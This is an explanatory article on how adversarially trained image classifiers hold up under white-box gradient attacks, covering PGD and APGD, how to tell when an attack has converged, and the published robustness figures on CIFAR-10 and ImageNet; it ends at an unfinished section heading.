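# How robust are adversarially trained and preprocessed image classifiers to strong white-box attacks?

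## What does it mean for a classifier to withstand a white-box attack?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input designed to make that prediction wrong. In the best-known kind, the attacker starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and alters the pixels so slightly that a person sees no change. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) dates the first work on such attacks against neural networks for images to 2013, though researchers had studied attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors well before that.

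In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights. They can use these to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error changes with each pixel's brightness, so they don't have to guess which pixels matter.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked images and regenerates them as the weights change. Another defence is preprocessing, which uses a transformation or a second network to clean the image before it reaches the classifier. A claim that either defence works has no clear meaning until the person making it specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and what counts as a successful attack.

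### The images

Researchers usually measure robustness on public collections of labelled images, and two matter most here. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, holds 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

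ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used in the annual recognition contest, which has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, in 1,000 classes. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check the labels. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five labelling mistakes. Some classes are very similar. For example, 120 of them are breeds of dog, and mistaking one breed for another counts as an error just as mistaking a dog for a truck does.

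### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They want it made explicit because a defence without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for an image of a cat (a targeted attack).

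For capabilities, write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The usual rule is that no single pixel value may move by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget:

maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the ℓ∞ distance between the two images, and the set of all images that satisfy the rule is the ℓ∞ ball around x. This ball is shaped like a box because each pixel value has its own interval, and the attacker may change every value by the maximum amount at once. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, add the condition that x′ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

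The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. The change to any one pixel is small, but with 17 whole-number settings for each of 3,072 values, the box around a typical CIFAR-10 picture contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, too many to try them all.

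The perturbation budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same, since otherwise the classifier's changed prediction might be correct. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

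Real attackers do not keep to such a box. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling case. Spammers draw their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture as crudely as they like, because the viewers are on their side. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Distances of this type are also a poor guide to what people see. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change by this measure.

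This seems right as a point about security, and a robustness figure for the ℓ∞ ball does not estimate how a deployed system will fare. The argument for studying the ball anyway is that it is precise enough for claims about it to be disproved. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited, but hold that a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Croce and colleagues likewise treat robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

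Searching for worst-case failures is also useful when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A deliberate search may find the failure.

### What the attacker knows

Boytsov and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A black-box attacker can submit images and read the probability that the classifier gives to each class. A gradient attacker can also obtain the gradient with respect to the image. An attacker with full access knows everything that training fixed, including the architecture and weights, and lacks only the random numbers that a randomised defence draws while it runs.

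Access to gradients is not enough for an attacker when a defence suffers from gradient masking, which means that the gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that do exist. Boytsov and colleagues trained a randomised defence for CIFAR-10 that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack, one that they designed specifically for that defence.

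Carlini and colleagues insist that the attacker must have full knowledge of the defence. They take this rule from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a replaceable key secret. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for each image meets this standard, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. A defence that adds one fixed random vector to every output does not, because anybody can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues regard success against attackers who are unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that is no evidence of anything further. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, since an attacker can always ignore what they know, but one that withstands every black-box attack may not withstand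 every white-box attack.

A threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of two defences that are equally robust even though an attacker needs one second to defeat the first and ten seconds to defeat the second.

### From a linear score to projected gradient descent

A model with three inputs shows how the attack works. Suppose its score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ plus a constant, its prediction is correct when the score is above zero, and the attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each input 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which means decreasing x₁ and x₃ and increasing x₂. The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 3.5). An example with a score of 0.3 therefore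 drops to −0.05, and the model misclassifies it. An example with a score of 0.4 is safe because no allowed change can lower the score by more than 0.35.

Random noise is much less effective than a deliberate attack. Of the eight ways to push three inputs up or down by 0.1, only one lowers the score by 0.35, and the next best lowers it by 0.25. With thousands of inputs, a random push almost never lines up with all the weights as a deliberate one does. If the example model had 3,072 inputs and the same average weight magnitude, a deliberate push of 8/255 per input would move the score by about 112.

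In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples mainly by this accumulation of tiny changes. They tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image it may be nearly so, and the same recipe then applies with the gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

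x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here y is the true label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sign reduces each of its values to +1 or −1. So the attacker computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

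For a linear classifier this single step is the best attack possible. For a network it is only an approximation, since the gradient at x may point the wrong way by the time the image has reached the edge of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ ball, it clips any value outside its interval to the nearest end. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 and a budget of 8 can go no higher than 108. If the attack has brought it to 107, another upward step of 2 would give 109, so the projection sets it to 108. A later step may lower it again if the gradient changes sign.

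The attack can start at x or at a random point in the box. Running it again from another random point is called a random restart, and the attacker keeps the most damaging result. The formula does not specify how many steps and restarts are enough for the attack to converge.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the worst loss that the attacker can cause:

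min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, δ is one such change, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If a developer could find weights that kept the inner maximum close to zero for every image, no attack within S would succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

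In their set-up, a training step on CIFAR-10 starts by drawing a batch of training images and moving each to a random point in its box. The program then holds the weights fixed and runs seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Four steps would move a value from the middle of its interval to the edge, so seven leave some room to change direction. Next, the program computes the gradient of the training loss on the attacked images, using their original correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. When the same image comes up again, the program attacks it from another random start and against the new weights. Training this way takes much more computation, because each update needs seven extra gradient computations.

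Adversarial training adjusts the weights using the gradient at the attacked image, even though the worst image changes as the weights do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the true worst case is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and seven steps of PGD find only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily over training. The quality of the inner attack also matters. When they trained with FGSM instead of PGD at large budgets, the network fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

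### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what a failed attack proves

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Leaving the image unmodified is allowed, so any image that counts as an error for clean accuracy also counts as one for robust accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

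Counting the inputs with a score above 0.35 gives the exact robust accuracy of the three-input model. For neural networks, the exact calculation is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for models of useful size. Researchers therefore report the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a specified attack, and call this robust accuracy too.

This figure is an upper bound on the true one. When an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the altered image lies inside the box and that its label is wrong. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe, because a search with particular settings can miss an adversarial example among the 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them.

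For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The weights and the perturbation budget were the same throughout, so the network's robustness did not change, and the stronger attacks only tightened the upper bound on it. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified about 1,270 without any attack, and twenty-step PGD broke roughly 4,150 more. The experiment shows only that this attack did not break the remaining 4,580.

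Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the best of them alone, if an image counts as robust only when none of the attacks breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another breaks images 21 to 60. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker can use whichever one works on each image, so the correct figure is 40%.

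Certified methods prove that no allowed change can alter the prediction on a given image, and the share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their leaderboard because this bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

Published upper bounds on robust accuracy have often been loose. Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of them, and the drop was more than 10% for 13. They traced part of the problem to ordinary PGD, whose fixed step size and usual loss function can both make it miss adversarial examples.

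## How does a PGD attack search, and when has it converged?

A PGD attack searches the ℓ∞ ball around the original image for the image with the highest loss. A neural network's loss can have many peaks, and PGD uses only the gradient at its current position, so it may reach a peak that isn't the highest. The attacker chooses the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

### Step size, steps and restarts

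Each PGD step moves a pixel value by exactly the step size α, however steep the loss is in that direction. With a budget of 8/255, the interval around each value is 16/255 wide, so a value needs eight steps of 2/255 to cross it. An attack with fewer steps therefore cannot reach every part of the ball from every random start. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, make the same calculation for steps of ε/6, where twelve steps are enough from any start. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10 to 40 such steps in the inner attack, and found that steps beyond the number needed to reach the boundary added little or no robustness.

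Small steps follow the loss gradient closely, but the attack may run out of steps before it reaches a high loss. Large steps cross the ball quickly but overshoot. At the extreme, a step size of 2ε moves each pixel value to one end of its interval, so the attack jumps between corners of the box.

Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 networks with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using 100 steps and five restarts for each. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the three sizes gave robust accuracies of 44.9%, 44.8% and 46.5%, so the two smaller sizes worked about equally well and the largest slightly worse. On a network that Zhang and Wang had trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, the accuracies were 67.4%, 66.8% and 57.3%, so testing only ε/10 would have overstated robustness by at least ten percentage points. Croce and Hein suspect that defences of this kind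 distort the loss so badly that ordinary gradient ascent fails, and that PGD with huge steps does better because it acts as an informed random search.

The result of a PGD attack can depend on its starting point, so the attack is restarted from several random points, each of which may lead to a different local maximum of the loss. If the network has no random component, repeating a run from the same point gives the same result. Restarts matter less in training because training already varies the starting point, and Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from several restarts per batch.

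### Many peaks of similar height

Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the starting point affects the result. They took five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image they drew 100,000 random points in the ball, ran PGD from each until the loss stopped rising, and recorded the final loss. They did this for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

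For each image and network, the final losses of the PGD runs formed a tight cluster without outliers. These losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. In the 20 runs that the researchers plotted step by step, the loss rose along similar curves and flattened out early.

The runs ended at different peaks. Their end points lay about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle. The loss surface therefore has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and a run does about equally well whichever one it reaches.

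From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, which uses only gradients of the loss, would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. As support, they noted that their networks, trained only against PGD, also withstood a range of other attacks.

The researchers conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. How rare these peaks would have to be to escape detection depends on the number of restarts. If one random start in 100,000 led to a higher peak, the experiment would still have a 37% chance of missing it on a given image. If one in a million did, the chance would be 90%. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the fraction of starting points that lead to a peak can easily be smaller than that. The experiment also covered only ten images, and the researchers had trained all the networks themselves.

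A more serious limitation is that all the runs maximised the same loss, cross-entropy. Raising it does not always bring an image closer to being misclassified. Suppose a network with ten labels gives the true label a probability of 0.20 and each of the others about 0.09. The prediction is correct, and the loss is 1.61. If the network instead gives the true label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss can therefore move towards the first outcome and miss the second.

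Croce and Hein compared a cross-entropy attack with one that targets nine wrong labels in turn and uses a loss based on the difference between two labels' scores. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.8% under the first attack and 44.3% under the second, which fits the conjecture well. On a network that Zhang and Xu trained with another variant, adversarial interpolation, it fell from 71.4% to 37.5%. Extra starts do not explain the gap, since the cross-entropy attack still left accuracy at 69.4% with five restarts. Both attacks use only gradients, so the conjecture cannot hold for every network.

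### A measure of convergence

A loss that has stopped rising does not reveal whether the attack has reached a peak or is merely stuck. Wang and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Write x₀ for the original image, xₖ for the image after k steps, and g for the gradient of the loss at xₖ. The FOSC value is

c(xₖ) = max over x in the ball of ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x₀, g⟩

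The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Moving from xₖ to a nearby image x changes the loss by roughly ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩, so FOSC is the largest further increase in loss that this linear approximation predicts anywhere in the ball. On the right-hand side, ε‖g‖₁ is the predicted increase from moving every pixel value by ε from x₀ in the direction that raises the loss, and the subtracted term is the part of that increase the attack has already achieved.

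In the earlier three-input model, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the budget is 0.1. If the loss is minus the score, FOSC is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 at the original input. It falls to 0.15 after the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.1, and to zero once every input has moved by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. Because the model is linear, that point has the highest loss possible within the budget.

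For any model, FOSC is a sum with one term per pixel value. Each term is the size of the gradient for that value, multiplied by how far the value can still move in the gradient's direction. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if each value either has a zero gradient or has already moved as far as allowed in the gradient's direction. At such a point, the attack can't make further progress by following the gradient.

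A clearly positive FOSC is evidence that the search is unfinished, but a FOSC of zero does not prove that it has succeeded, because the gradient describes the loss only near xₖ. Suppose a single input x can range from −1 to 1, with an original value of 0 and a loss of x² + 0.5x. At x = −1 the slope is −1.5, so the attack would decrease x further, but the boundary blocks it. FOSC is zero there even though the loss is only 0.5, compared with 1.5 at the opposite edge. FOSC is also zero at x = −0.25, where the slope is zero and the loss is at its lowest. If a network's gradients round to zero in the computer's arithmetic, FOSC is zero even before the attack has moved.

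Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a small network they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the test images with ten PGD steps and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly. When they followed 20 individual images, FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. FOSC is easier to interpret than the loss because it has the same end point for every image. Its values are harder to compare between networks, since multiplying the loss by ten also multiplies FOSC by ten.

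If FOSC is still positive after steps that total more than ε in length, the gradient must have changed sign along the way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a variant of adversarial training, proves this for a single input. If all the steps had pointed the same way, the input would have reached the edge of the ε-ball and FOSC would be zero.

### How a fixed step size leads to cycles

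Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value is three levels above its original, and the attack starts at the original and moves in steps of two levels. The value goes to +2, then to +4, and then the gradient moves it back to +2. It alternates between these two values for as long as the attack runs and never reaches +3.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that whole images often get caught in such cycles. All the cycles they observed were on the boundary of the ball, where at least one pixel value has changed by the maximum allowed. Many cycles were two images long, though longer ones also occurred, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On one CIFAR-10 network, one run began to alternate between two images after 845 steps, and another settled into a cycle of four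 after 934.

Their remedy is to stop the attack on an image as soon as it returns to an earlier perturbation. Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so the program computes a hash of each, a short number that serves as a fingerprint, and checks whether that number has already occurred. The attack also stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

Stopping plain PGD when it returns to an earlier image gives the same result as using the whole budget. Each step depends only on the current image, so the attack would repeat the same sequence of images, and the program has already checked that the network classifies all of them correctly. This requires a fixed step size, no momentum and a network that always returns the same gradient for the same image. Two different perturbations could in principle share a hash and stop the attack wrongly, but the robust accuracies with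 and without cycle detection matched on all twelve networks that Doldo and colleagues tested.

With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, the number of steps saved varied widely. Both versions of the attack stopped at the first success, so the difference in steps comes from the cycles alone.

| Dataset | Networks tested | Reduction in total PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% |
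| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% for two, about 96% for two |

The number of steps is a poor measure of how thorough an attack was. On one CIFAR-10 network, attacks on the images that survived began to cycle after 35 steps on average, so the remaining 965 steps of a 1,000-step attack only repeated earlier perturbations. On two CIFAR-100 networks, attacks on most of the surviving images had still not repeated a perturbation after 1,000 steps. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network.

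The guarantee covers only that particular PGD run. The robust accuracies that Doldo and colleagues reported were within 1 percentage point of those from the RobustBench leaderboard's larger set of attacks for all but one of the ImageNet networks, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. A PGD run can therefore miss many adversarial examples even when more iterations would provably find nothing new.

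An attacker can use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR networks with a budget of 500 steps per image, restarting from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first cycle. This agrees with the tight clusters Mądry and colleagues found and extends their result from ten images to whole test sets.

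### An adaptive step size

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) doesn't require the attacker to choose a fixed step size. It starts with large steps to explore the ball and shortens them when progress slows. The attacker sets only the total number of steps.

The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the ball. In later steps, APGD computes the ordinary PGD update and combines it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement:

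xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here zₖ₊₁ is the image that plain PGD would have moved to. The algorithm records the image with the highest loss so far.

Auto-PGD decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the intervals shrink from 22 steps to 6. The step size halves if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, that means fewer than 17 of the 22 steps. The step size also halves if it stayed the same at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss found has not increased since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

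These rules deal with the swinging pixel value. An attack that alternates between two images can raise the loss on at most half its steps, which is below 75%, so APGD would halve the step size at the next checkpoint. With steps of one level instead of two, the value can reach +3.

APGD's checkpoints are set as fractions of the total budget, so a 1,000-step run explores at its initial step size for 220 steps before it can reduce it. Croce and Hein found that longer APGD runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss, whereas PGD with a fixed step size levelled off early. The first 100 steps of a long APGD run therefore can't replace a complete 100-step run.

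With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than all six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. But the average gain was modest, with a robust accuracy of 54.0% against 54.8% for the best fixed-step version. APGD did worse mostly on networks where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is stronger than plain PGD. In their comparison on seven CIFAR networks, PGD with restarts gave the lower robust accuracy on five, sometimes by more than ten points. But one of their figures looks wrong. For a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.4% under APGD with cross-entropy, while Croce and Hein had measured 61.5% on the same network with the same budget ε and fewer steps. A longer run should not leave accuracy eight points higher, so a problem with how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD seems more likely than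 a weakness in the method, and their comparison is not good evidence against it.

### What a long attack costs

Each step requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Attacking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 1,000 steps and five restarts therefore takes up to 10,000 × 1,000 × 5 = 50 million forward and backward passes. Ordinary training on the 50,000 training images would use that much computation in 1,000 epochs. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps, which needs eight forward and backward passes per image, would use it in 125 epochs.

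On ImageNet, a single 1,000-step run on the 50,000 validation images also takes 50 million passes through the network. Doldo and colleagues equate this with 100 passes over the training set, but the training set has 1,281,167 images, so it equals only about 39.

The actual amount of computation is lower, because the attacker can skip images that the network already misclassifies and stop working on an image once an attack succeeds. Most of the remaining computation is spent on robust images, so a long attack takes the most computation on the best defences. On the CIFAR-10 network whose surviving images entered a cycle after 35 steps on average, cycle detection cut a single run of 1,000 steps per image from about 6 million steps in total to 216,000.

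*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports running times on one Nvidia H100 GPU. A 100-step APGD run with cross-entropy took about four and a half minutes on a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network and 23 minutes on a much larger 70-layer one. Running 1,000 steps with five restarts requires fifty times as much computation, so it would take roughly 4 and 19 hours. That is practical for a single evaluation, but slow for a developer who wants to test every version of a defence.

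More steps are also not always the best use of time. On the 28-layer network, the cross-entropy run left robust accuracy at 70.3%. A version of APGD that changes its loss function during the run left it at 67.4% in almost the same time. An attack that targeted nine labels one after another reached 67.3%, but took 32 minutes.

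## Does a longer attack break adversarially trained models?

A network trained on multi-step PGD attacks usually loses several percentage points of robust accuracy as the test attack grows from about ten steps to a hundred. It loses much less after that, even at 1,000 steps. Some related defences lost nearly all their robust accuracy under longer attacks, including adversarial logit pairing, which had the best reported white-box accuracy on ImageNet at the time.

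### The networks of Mądry and colleagues

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on untargeted attacks of 40 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. Under the same attack, its accuracy on the test images was 93.2%. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Adding restarts lowered accuracy more than adding steps, but it took a total of 800 steps per image, compared with 100.

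A much more extensive attack of the same kind lowered accuracy little further, if at all. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained a similar MNIST network with the same training attack and tested it with 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to two million steps per image. Its accuracy was still 88.0%. They used only 1,000 test images, so the difference of about one point from the earlier 89.3% could be chance.

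On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step attacks was 50.0% accurate under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, and other attack settings made no significant difference. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) later reduced its accuracy to 44.5% with an attack that targets each wrong label in turn, and Croce and Hein reached 44.3% with a similar attack. The thirteen extra steps in the original paper lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and these much heavier attacks lowered it by at most another 1.5.

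### From 40 steps to 1,000

Accuracy also stays nearly flat over a longer range of attack steps in recent CIFAR-10 networks. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) describe a variant of adversarial training that reuses attacked images from earlier passes through the data. They trained an 18-layer network on ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, then tested it with longer untargeted attacks. Accuracy was 52.23% at 40 steps, 52.13% at 200, and 52.10% at both 500 and 1,000.

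On 10,000 test images, the last 960 steps caused 13 more misclassifications. Twenty restarts of the 40-step attack, which take 800 steps per image, caused 41 more than a single run and left accuracy at 51.82%. Restarts were again the better use of computing time, although neither method changed accuracy much.

Mahdi and colleagues took the flat curve as evidence that their network does not suffer from gradient masking. It is some evidence of that, but it doesn't show that 52% is close to the true robust accuracy. Another network, which they trained longer by the same method, scored 53.0% under 40 steps with five restarts but only 49.8% under AutoAttack.

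Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. On the seven CIFAR networks, they ran untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255, once with a limit of 500 steps and once with 1,000. Doubling the limit did not change accuracy on four of these networks and lowered it by at most 0.09 percentage points, or nine images, on the other three.

For the five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 4/255, attacks that succeeded only after step 100 could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points on any network. Successful attacks took between 3.6 and 3.9 steps on average, and this average would be much higher if many of them had needed more than 100 steps. The 0.9-point limit assumes the extreme case, in which all the other successful attacks needed only one step.

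### Feature denoising on ImageNet

Accuracy takes more attack steps to level off when the perturbation budget is larger. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, four times the usual one. They had noticed that small changes to the pixels produce a lot of noise in a network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that record where the network has detected a pattern in an image.

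As a remedy, they added four denoising blocks to a 152-layer network. In the best version, a block replaces the features at each location with a weighted average of the features at all locations, giving more weight to similar ones. A small layer of learned weights then processes the result, and the block adds it back to the original features to preserve useful detail. The attacker can compute gradients through these blocks just as through the rest of the network.

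Xie and colleagues trained the whole network on 30-step targeted attacks and tested it with targeted attacks, choosing each target label at random. Accuracy fell from 55.7% at 10 steps to 45.5% at 100 and 42.6% at 2,000, so most of the drop came in the first 100 steps. Accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same network without the blocks, also adversarially trained, fell from 52.5% at 10 steps to 39.2% at 2,000. The blocks improved accuracy by about the same amount at 10 steps (3.2 points) as at 2,000 (3.4 points).

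Testing another version of the design with only 10 attack steps would have been misleading. When Xie and colleagues removed the small learned layer from each block, accuracy at 10 steps was 52.1%, about the same as for the network with no blocks. At 100 steps it was only 36.8%, lower than the accuracy of the network with no blocks at 2,000 steps.

These results depend heavily on the choice of targeted attacks. Making a network label a terrier as a truck is much harder than making it choose another breed of terrier. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, defended the choice by arguing that confusing two similar breeds is not a meaningful failure. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, replied that a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also resists untargeted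 attacks. With untargeted attacks and the same budget of 16/255, Qin and colleagues found that every ImageNet network they tested fell below 8% accuracy, including the one with feature denoising. The 42.6% therefore measures how often the network resists being pushed towards a random label, and greatly overstates its resistance to an attacker who will accept any mistake.

### Short attacks that cannot cross the box

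Much of the early drop occurred because the short attacks had too few steps to cross the interval around each pixel value. The ten-step attack on the denoising network used steps of 1.6/255, so it could move a value by at most 16/255, while the interval was 32/255 wide. If the random start placed a value at one end of the interval, the attack could not reach the far half.

The table compares short and long attacks on adversarially trained networks, each with one random start. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

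| Network | Budget | Training attack | Short attack | Share of the interval it can cross | Long attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 steps, untargeted | 40 steps: 93.2% | 67% | 100 steps: 91.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 steps, untargeted | 7 steps: 50.0% | 88% | 20 steps: 45.8% |
| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 10 steps, untargeted | 10 steps: 16.0% | 63% | 400 steps: 7.6% |
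| Mosbach and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 16/255 | 10 steps, targeted | 10 steps: 25.5% | 63% | 400 steps: 19.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet, no blocks | 16/255 | 30 steps, targeted | 10 steps: 52.5% | 50% | 2,000 steps: 39.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet, denoising | 16/255 | 30 steps, targeted | 10 steps: 55.7% | 50% | 2,000 steps: 42.6% |

None of the short attacks could cross the whole interval, so they tested all of these networks less severely than the budget implies. Mosbach and colleagues also doubled the step size for their 400-step attacks, so the extra steps alone may not explain the drop in those two rows. Their CIFAR-10 network is the worst case in the table, losing more than half of its remaining accuracy, but it was small and was tested at twice the usual budget.

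### Adversarial logit pairing

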